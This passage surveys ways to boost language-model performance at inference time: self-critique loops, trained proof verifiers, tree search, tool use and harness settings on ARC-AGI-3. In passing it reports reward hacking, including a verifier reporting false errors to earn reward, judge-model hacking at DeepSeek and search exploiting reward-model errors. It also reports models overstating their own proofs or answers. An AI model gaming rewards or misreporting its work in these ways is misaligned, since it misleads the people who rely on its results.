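1. The model writes a proof. The prompt tells it to value rigour over reaching an answer, and to admit it if the proof is incomplete.
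2. The model reviews and improves its draft. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning tokens, which matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up the first 32,768.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, lists every problem and labels it a critical error or a gap in the justification.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and deletes false alarms.
5. The model revises the proof, and the system returns to step 3.

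The system accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. If the checks are independent and each catches a certain flaw 70% of the time, the flaw gets through all five only 0.2% of the time. A sound proof that each check wrongly faults 10% of the time still passes all five 59% of the time. When a sound proof fails, the model can keep its argument and explain it more clearly. Repeating the check doesn't help with a flaw that the model can't detect.

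With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the base model, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, or 83%. The same three models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% on *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems as soon as they come out. Even for those scores, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected the one it rated highest.

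The comparison has some weaknesses. The 83% is based on the proofs that Huang and Yang published, whereas human graders marked the MathArena solutions. The system also ran as many times as needed, so it may have used far more computation. In the first experiments, Gemini got a general hint for two of the problems, although it later solved both without hints, using more computation.

A university competition held after Huang and Yang released their code gives cleaner evidence. MathArena ran the system itself, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among the 434 human competitors. With the system, it scored 94.5%, enough for third place. The gain is too large to doubt, but part of it must come from the extra reasoning tokens rather than the criticism.

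All three models failed the sixth Olympiad problem. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid, and the loop never produced a proof without that mistake.

### Training the critic

Training can also improve self-correction. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to write proofs and judge them. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

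Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. Mathematicians gave proofs a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores closely. But it could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real, and made its verdict part of the reward. The checker's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

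The proof writer then had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. If the reasons given in the assessment are sound whenever its verdict is right, the rewards are:

| Proof | The model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1 |
| Rigorous | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
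| Fatally flawed | Rigorous | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore pays better than hiding it, and finding the flaw and fixing it before finishing pays best of all.

Shao and colleagues tested the trained model on problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, letting it revise each proof up to seven times or until it gave itself full marks. Average scores rose substantially when the model was allowed more revisions. When it picked the best of 32 revised proofs by its own marks, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. Both results rely on scores from the project's own verifier, so errors in that verifier could have distorted them.

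For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight of the reports from its checks, favouring reports that found problems. It then wrote a revision for each pair. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. These scores reflect the training and the search together, so they don't show how much revision contributed.

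### Revise or start again

A system with computation left can revise an old answer or generate a new one. If the answer is known to be wrong, the system should choose whichever is more likely to produce a correct one. A slip in the last line of a long argument favours revision, while a mistaken approach favours starting again, because the old draft may lead the model back to the same idea. If it is unclear whether the answer is wrong, a fresh attempt also adds an independent vote.

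Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, propose a rule for dividing the budget between revisions and new attempts. The system starts with four attempts and asks the model to correct each one, or to copy it exactly if nothing is wrong. The revisions use greedy decoding, so once the model copies an answer exactly, asking again would only produce the same text. The system then keeps that answer as a vote and uses the freed computation for a new attempt. When the budget runs out, the system returns the most common answer.

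They tested the rule on small open models. With a 7-billion-weight model on MATH-500, 49% of first revisions changed nothing, and changes to the final answer became rare after four rounds. The rule scored 84.6%, the same as using the whole budget to generate fresh attempts and take a vote among them. Without new attempts to replace the finished ones, it scored 81.5%. Most of the benefit came from these new attempts, which added 3 to 6 points, while revising the original four answers added at most 2.5.

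Across models and tests, the best guide to whether revision was worthwhile was the share of revisions that repaired an answer minus the share that damaged one, or (1 − p)r − pd. The rule beat plain voting by 1.3 points on average when this difference was above 0.25%, but lost by 8.7 points when it was negative. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, voting was better for all five models tested, by as much as 20.4 points. Two of the largest gains from revision came from correcting the format of one model's final answers, not from better reasoning.

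Revision was faster than voting because a model can check many tokens of copied text at once but has to write new text one token at a time. On a sample of the MATH-500 problems, the revision rule took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and voting took 176.5, with the same accuracy. But running more attempts side by side can also make voting faster. When Bilal and colleagues gave both methods the same limit on sequential steps, the two were equally accurate, and voting needed less than half the computation.

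## Tree search over partial solutions

Voting, best-of-N and revision all work with complete answers. Tree search scores unfinished ones and extends the most promising.

The clearest evidence that tree search can greatly improve a network's performance comes from the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero with and without its search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. Search added more than 2,000 points even though the network had already learned from its own searches during training, a loop that a later section covers.

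Under the Elo formula, a lead of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1. Nobody could measure such odds directly, so the gap was estimated from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength. One of these, the AlphaGo Fan version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144, slightly above the later network without search.

### One simulation, step by step

AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, its network gives a probability for each move, P, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search builds a tree of positions linked by moves. For each move it also records the number of visits, N, and the average value of the positions reached through it, Q. It then runs many simulations, each with four steps:

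1. **Select.** Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest Q + U, until the path leaves the known tree.
2. **Expand.** Add the new position to the tree, with N and Q at zero for each of its moves.
3. **Evaluate.** Ask the network for the position's value and for the probabilities of its moves.
4. **Back up.** Return along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average value. (What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign changes from one turn to the next.)

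The term U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

The constant c sets how much the search explores. A move gets a large bonus if the network assigns it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

Suppose c is 1 and a position has three possible moves. After ten simulations, the figures are:

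| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.16 | −0.14 |

The next simulation follows B. If the new position has a value of 0.5, B's average rises from 0.20 to 0.30. If the averages then stay the same, the next seven simulations also follow B, giving it ten visits to A's seven, before one follows A again. In a match, the program plays the most visited move, so at this point it would play B, although the network initially gave A twice the probability.

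The search can correct the network because it evaluates positions several moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. But it depends on judging those positions well. *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post about AlphaGo, reports that one of the original AlphaGo's networks, playing without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

### Trading training for search

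Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the game Hex to measure how much search can make up for less training. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, players searched trees of 1 to 512 positions per move. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the search needed by a factor of about fifteen.

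So a player that needs to search 300 positions per move would need only 20 after ten times as much training. Which option takes less compute overall depends on how often the player will be used, because training happens once and search is repeated for every move. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggests the reason is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

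Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won, much as in best-of-N with a perfect verifier, though the match may be a coincidence. This relation between computation and win rate may not hold elsewhere, because 9×9 Hex is simple enough that a perfect player can be trained on one graphics card in about three hours.

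### From board positions to text

A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass. A language model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, which allows ten billion sequences of two tokens. Most tree searches over text therefore treat a longer piece of text as one move, such as a line of a calculation or a fixed number of tokens. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during training, found that 256 tokens per move worked best, which allows up to 64 moves within a limit of 16,384 tokens. Longer moves gave the search fewer places to branch and made it less likely to find a correct solution.

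Nobody can list every possible 256-token move, so the system samples a few from the model. These samples may all express the same idea in different words, and the move needed for the solution may not be among them.

Evaluation is harder too. A finished game of Go has a clear winner, which provides a reliable signal for training the network. To evaluate half a proof or half an essay, a system has to prompt the model to rate it, train a reward model to score steps, or complete the text several times and check the results. Errors compound if the search permanently discards partial solutions. If the evaluator keeps the right path 90% of the time at each of ten steps, the path survives only about 35% of the time. Best-of-N, by contrast, chooses only once, after the answers are complete.

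A comment on *Planning in LLMs* also points out that a Go program searches with a perfect simulator, which can produce every position there is to learn from, while a language model exploring its own text gets no new information about the outside world. The model can still work out consequences of what it knows, as it does in a chain of thought, but it can't discover that a remembered fact is wrong.

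### Tree of Thoughts and its successors

The best-known early system is Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. They tested it on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 proposed possible operations and judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. After each operation, the system kept the five most promising partial solutions.

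Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 with a single chain of thought solved 4%. With 100 chains of thought per puzzle, at least one was right for only 49% of the puzzles, so the gain didn't come just from having more attempts. But the puzzle suits tree search unusually well, because a solution has only three moves and a dead end is often easy to recognise. An ordinary program can solve every puzzle of this kind by trying all the combinations.

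In 2025, Guan and colleagues at Microsoft applied tree search to competition mathematics with rStar-Math. The model wrote code alongside each step, the system discarded steps whose code failed, and a second small model scored the rest. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on the MATH benchmark. Only part of this gain is amplification, because the researchers also retrained both models over several rounds on solutions the search had found.

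Another 2025 method, adaptive-branching search from Inoue and colleagues at Sakana AI, uses the scores so far to decide at each point in the tree whether to generate a new candidate answer or refine an existing one. It did better than both repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search on coding and engineering tasks.

The right way to value a partial solution also depends on how the system will use it. AlphaGo Zero averages the values below each move, but a system that returns only its best answer should value a draft by the expected score of its best completion. Suppose completions of one draft score 6 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and completions of another score 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow bell curves, the best of 100 completions should score about 8.5 for the first draft and 10 for the second, so the system should spend its computation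 on the second despite its lower average.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sample several partial solutions, complete each a few times, and fit a bell curve to the highest scores. They then spend the rest of the budget on the partial solution with the highest predicted best score. The method found higher-scoring answers than best-of-N with the same budget. But the scores came from a reward model, so they are subject to over-optimisation and don't directly show that more answers were right.

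### When plain sampling does as well

Other comparisons at equal budgets are less favourable to tree search. In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search, a simple tree search that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions after each step. On competition mathematics, beam search beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse. It helped on harder problems, but on easy ones more search could lower accuracy by exploiting errors in the reward model.

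In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Ziru Chen and colleagues found that an evaluator needed to be at least 90% accurate before more elaborate searches clearly beat ranking complete answers. The language models they used as evaluators were less accurate than that, and with them tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods, with almost no improvement in results.

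DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion early in developing its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, summarises the reasons DeepSeek gave for abandoning two approaches. The first was scoring individual steps. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and using a model as the judge led to reward hacking. The second was Monte Carlo tree search. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each point, which could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The search also needed a model to evaluate partial solutions, which DeepSeek found hard to train. Without that model, the system couldn't improve by learning from its own searches the way AlphaGo Zero had.

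DeepSeek instead relied on rewards for correct final answers, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. R1's success shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need tree search. It's weaker evidence that tree search can't help, because DeepSeek mainly tried it for training and reported difficulties rather than a controlled comparison.

### Board games played in text

Board games make it possible to test tree search with a language model that has a good evaluator. For *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights on written records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, which is chess with shuffled starting positions. Given a board as text, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned the chess estimates from Stockfish, a chess engine.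 The model can also write out the board that results from a move.

The model therefore supplies the moves, the evaluations and the rules, and a separate program uses them to run Monte Carlo tree search. If the model writes something the program can't read, the search avoids that branch. Such failures are rare. Even on randomly generated chess boards unlike those in normal games, the model wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

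| Simulations per chess move | Estimated Elo | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 286 |

By the Elo formula, a player with a 286-point rating lead is expected to score about 84% of the points in a match. The absolute ratings are rough, because Schultz and colleagues anchored them to fast games that the searching system is too slow to play. The gain is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, perhaps partly because strong chess players often draw, which leaves less room for a large rating lead.

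With 100 simulations, the rating rose by 244 points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex. Some of this gain may not come from search, because the baseline in these two games used the model's single most likely estimate for each move, while the search used an average over all its estimates. In chess, switching to the average added 48 points on its own. For Hex, a conventional program also had to supply the rules.

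Schultz and colleagues then trained the model to do the search itself. They converted search trees into text and trained the model further on this text and the original data. In a single response, the new version writes out the promising moves, the replies to them and the resulting evaluations, then chooses a move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In one position, the model first ranked a move that didn't win highest. After writing out its top three moves and looking one step further, it found the only winning move.

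The model played better when its written search was longer, and it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. The written search is a chain of thought that follows a prescribed method. This worked because Stockfish could label as many positions as the researchers wanted. They say that how to build good evaluations for general conversation is an open question.

### AlphaProof

Mathematics in Lean has some of the advantages of a board game. A proof starts with a goal and a list of known facts, and each command, called a tactic, changes them. Lean rejects invalid tactics and confirms when the proof is complete. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system built on this basis.

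AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed. A search much like AlphaGo Zero's then chooses which states to explore. If the estimated number of remaining tactics is T, the search gives a move the value

Q = γ^(T − 1)

where γ is a number slightly below 1, so a state closer to a complete proof gets a higher value. Lean doesn't say whether half a proof is promising. But it gives a reliable verdict on every finished attempt, and the network learns its estimates from successful ones.

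Several changes adapt the search to proofs:

- If two tactics lead to the same state, the search merges them, so different wordings of one idea don't fill up the tree.
- The search samples more tactics at states it visits often, in case the first few didn't include the right one.
- When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, since one failure would make the rest useless.
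- There is no opponent, so the search never has to commit to a move. It can return to any earlier state until it finds a proof or runs out of computation.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on the problem in front of it. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof practises on those it can prove or disprove. This changes the weights, so it goes beyond amplification as defined here. Computation is measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip:

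| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added 10 to 12 percentage points. General training beforehand made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. Jones found the same kind of trade-off between training and search in Hex.

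At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, and solved neither combinatorics problem. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

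Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. The main training had already used about 80,000 TPU-days. Another 100,000 TPU-days went into translating a million problems into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

### Gold medals with and without a tree

A year later, systems with and without tree search reached gold-medal level. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that still uses tree search. The system plans a proof in ordinary mathematical language, breaks the plan into smaller claims, and searches for a Lean proof of each. OpenAI reached the same level with a general-purpose reasoning model and no formal verification, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Huang and Yang's loop of criticism and revision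 didn't use a proof checker either.

Some newer Lean provers have also replaced the explicit tree with reasoning inside the model, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. The early ones performed much worse than AlphaProof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, solved 5.3% of a set of Putnam problems, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the same set with two TPU-minutes of search, although the two systems were trained very differently.

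## Tools and the program around the model

AlphaProof could search for proofs because a separate program, Lean, did something the network couldn't do reliably: check every step. A language model can get similar help from a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. The model itself only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a request, and the harness does the rest:

1. The harness describes the available tools in the prompt, with the inputs that each one takes.
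2. The model writes as usual. When it wants a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a program between two markers.
3. The harness recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the text.
5. The model continues, with the result now part of its input.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of calls. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes each turn by the question, the history so far, and the state of the sandbox, an isolated environment where the code runs. Variables and results stay in the sandbox between calls, so the model can build on an earlier computation without repeating it. If the model isn't allowed to run code, the process is just an ordinary chain of thought.

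### Counting polygons

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) give an example from Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained to use Python. The problem is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which there is a polygon with m sides of length a, n sides of a different length b, and all its corners on a circle of radius a + b.

The model began in text. Seen from the centre of the circle, the angles that the sides span must add up to a full turn. With x = a/(a + b), this means

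m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then needed to know for which pairs this equation has a solution with x between 0 and 1, leaving out x = 1/2, where a and b are equal. It wrote a program, slightly condensed here:

```python
from math import asin, pi

def gap(m, n, x):
    return m*asin(x/2) + n*asin((1 - x)/2) - pi

count = 0
for m in range(1, 101):
    for n in range(1, 101):
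        if any(gap(m, n, lo) * gap(m, n, hi) < 0
               for lo, hi in [(0.0001, 0.4999), (0.5001, 0.9999)]):
            count += 1
print(count)
```

If the gap is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between. The program checks for this sign change for all 10,000 pairs. The harness ran the program and added a single number, 940, to the text, and the model gave that number as its answer.

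The answer is right, but the interpreter guaranteed only the arithmetic, so a wrong equation would have produced a wrong number. The program would also miss any pair for which the gap crosses zero twice within an interval. That doesn't happen in this problem, but if it had, the output would not have shown it.

### What a tool can supply

Python multiplies two 20-digit whole numbers correctly every time, while a model working in text can get any digit wrong. Python is less exact with decimals. In another of Lin and Xu's examples, the interpreter returned about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ when the true value was 0, and the model had to recognise this as a rounding error.

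Search supplies facts that are too recent, private or obscure to be in the model's weights. For example, it can find the old lottery numbers that GPT-5.4 could neither recall nor recognise.

Files and databases extend the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks overflow it. A common solution is compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, but the summary may leave out something that matters later, such as why a fix failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model working in the coding program Codex can instead keep notes when the window fills up, and search the earlier text for anything the notes omit.

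Text alone can show that a model's theory contradicts itself, but tools can also show that the theory is wrong about the world. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox while it played the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules a player has to discover. In a maze with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

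### Early systems

In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) taught models of 220 million to 3 billion weights to write a tool request, wait for the result and then answer. For general-knowledge questions, training started with only 150 examples of using a search tool. The models then tried their own searches on other questions, and the researchers trained them further on the searches that led to right answers. After two rounds, the smallest model with search scored higher than the largest without it. But the search was unusually easy because the index contained only passages that answered some question in the dataset.

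A model without tools calculated that a car travelling at 535 miles per hour takes 8.5 hours to cover 2,450 miles. With a calculator, it produced the right answer, 4.58 hours.

Other early systems combined text and tools in different ways. In PAL (Gao et al., 2022), the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter computes the answer. ReAct (Yao et al., 2022) alternates written reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page, so the model can revise its plan after each result. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) learned when to call a tool without people labelling examples. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text and trained on those whose results made the following words easier to predict.

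### Can tools reach what text can't?

Lin and Xu use two proofs to argue that tools, besides making a model more accurate, let it reach solutions it can't produce with text alone.

The first uses a hypothetical problem whose solution includes the m-bit output of a random function. A model with access to the function can look up the output, while a model without access has to guess it, so its chance of writing the same solution is smaller by a factor of 2ᵐ. For large m, that chance falls below any practical threshold.

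This is correct, but it applies more to looking up facts than to calculation. By construction, no amount of reasoning reveals the output of a random function. Lin and Xu present the function as an idealised version of practical ones such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits. But SHA-256 follows a fixed procedure, which a model could in principle work through in a long enough chain of thought.

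The second proof is about length. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking them one at a time in text takes at least ten million tokens. More generally, the length of a program can stay almost constant as a problem grows, while a written-out calculation gets longer. So for any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which the written-out calculation no longer fits. The model can still do anything it could do in text, because it doesn't have to use the tool.

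This argument is more relevant to real models, but it depends on some generous assumptions:

- **The model has to follow the same method in text.** Lin and Xu compare methods, not answers. Writing out 10,000 checks for the polygon problem would take far more than the 16,384 tokens they allowed, but there is a shortcut. The sign of the gap near x = 0 depends on whether n is above 6, near x = 1 on whether m is above 6, and at x = 1/2 on whether m + n is above 12. Counting the pairs for which the sign changes gives 910 + 30 = 940 in a few lines.
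- **Running the program is free.** The budget counts tokens but not computing time. A program that tries every route through 30 cities is short, but it wouldn't finish within the age of the universe.
- **The data is already within the program's reach.** If the model has to copy a large network into its code link by link, the program grows with the network too. Reading the network from a file avoids this.

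The proof therefore shows that some methods are practical only with a tool. This does not matter for a given problem if the model can find a short argument instead, but whether it can has to be tested.

### Scores with and without tools

Lin and Xu measured coverage on the 2025 AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level questions:

| Attempts per problem | AIME, text only | AIME, with Python | Omni-MATH, text only | Omni-MATH, with Python |
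|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH, four attempts with Python solved more problems than 64 attempts without it. At 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solved only with Python and 1.8% only without it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in the coverage test seems to be the original Qwen3-8B. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in text mostly improves results when the model gets few attempts, so Python probably explains most of the gap at 256 attempts. The gap at one attempt is harder to attribute. The limit of 16,384 tokens may also have cut off some long text-only solutions.

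Even on problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as poorly suited to computation, Python raised the share solved at least once in 256 attempts by about nine percentage points. Lin and Xu take this as evidence that the model uses code to explore ideas. That seems plausible, but the test checked only final answers, and a numerical experiment can lead a model to the right answer without a proof.

The researchers trained another version to use code earlier, but its accuracy on the AIME stayed the same. Its first call came about 1,000 tokens into the answer on average, down from about 4,000, and it made 3.3 calls per problem, up from 1.3.

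Published scores for the leading models of 2026 often include tools, with no matching score for the model alone. OpenAI lists scores with tools on Humanity's Last Exam of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. It lists no scores without tools for this test, so readers can't tell from the list how much the tools contributed. On BrowseComp, which tests long web searches, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. A BrowseComp score without tools would mostly measure what the models remember.

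A model with web access may also find the test's answers online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists blocked pages for both tests. ARC Prize doesn't allow web search in its own testing, because a search query could leak its unpublished puzzles.

Tools add little where models already do well without them. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize runs without code execution by default, so code could add at most five points. The mathematics results in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* also suggest that many problems don't need a tool. GPT-OSS-120B used a tool on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, but both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME.

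### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can greatly affect a model's performance even when it supplies no calculator or search engine. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to what the official harness discarded.

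After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and discoveries behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed two settings to keep the model's reasoning from turn to turn and to compact old messages instead of dropping them. The score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

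ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting the conversation. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on both, using games that aren't public:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
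| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference on the standard harness and almost none on the adapted one, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to redo it every turn, and a higher setting gives it more room to do so. That doesn't explain why the "none" setting beat "low" on the standard harness. ARC Prize runs each test once, so some of the difference may be chance.

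The adapted harness improved accuracy while also using less computation at every setting, whereas most amplification methods use more computation to improve accuracy. In the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

### Does the gain belong to the model?

ARC Prize designed its benchmark to measure the model's own intelligence. As The Decoder reports, it excluded custom harnesses because they can contain their builders' intelligence. The best evidence for this worry is a test with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. On this view, a generally intelligent system should manage with a minimal interface that is the same for every model.

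OpenAI replies that no score measures a model in isolation. It trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products give them that access, so a harness that removes that reasoning tests them under conditions that users don't face.

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, distinguishes harnesses built for the test from general settings. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if they weren't made for the benchmark and are available to every API user, as long as the settings and the cost are reported. ARC Prize called OpenAI's result "real and useful", according to the digest MINT Research, but didn't at first include results from such settings in its verified scores.

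Others give the program more of the credit. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapted harness than at maximum effort on the standard one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the top score relied on proprietary software. ARC Prize can read the notes a model writes when it uses the standard harness, but not the reasoning that the adapted harness preserves.

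Chollet's distinction seems right. Keeping the model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, so the model still has to work them out itself. With a hand-written strategy for one game, people have done part of that work. But credit can't be divided between model and harness in fixed shares, because the same kind of harness change can help one model more than another. On the standard harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness then added another 37 points, while the same kind of change added only 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

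Comparing scores is misleading when the model and the set-up both change. OpenAI's launch table puts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and a footnote explains the different set-up. TNW admits that its early coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat.

A result from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, is harder to judge. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, against 30.16% with the official one. ARC Prize restricts access to the other games, so the higher score presumably comes from the public ones, which a developer can study in advance. Harnesses can also have large effects outside games. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions an experimental harness that more than doubled the model's performance on one test of AI research skills.

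### When a tool call goes wrong

A tool can't help if the model doesn't call it. Lin and Xu's model ran no code in 4 of its 16 attempts at one hard AIME problem. A model may also fail to look up a fact when it writes as if it knows the answer. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Tool results can also mislead. Python's `range(1, 100)` stops at 99, so if the polygon program had used it, the program would have printed 930, which looks as plausible as 940. Separate attempts are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a vote would probably catch it. An empty search result may mean that the fact is false or that the query was badly worded. Counting "not found" as support for an answer made *FINEVERIFY* much less accurate.

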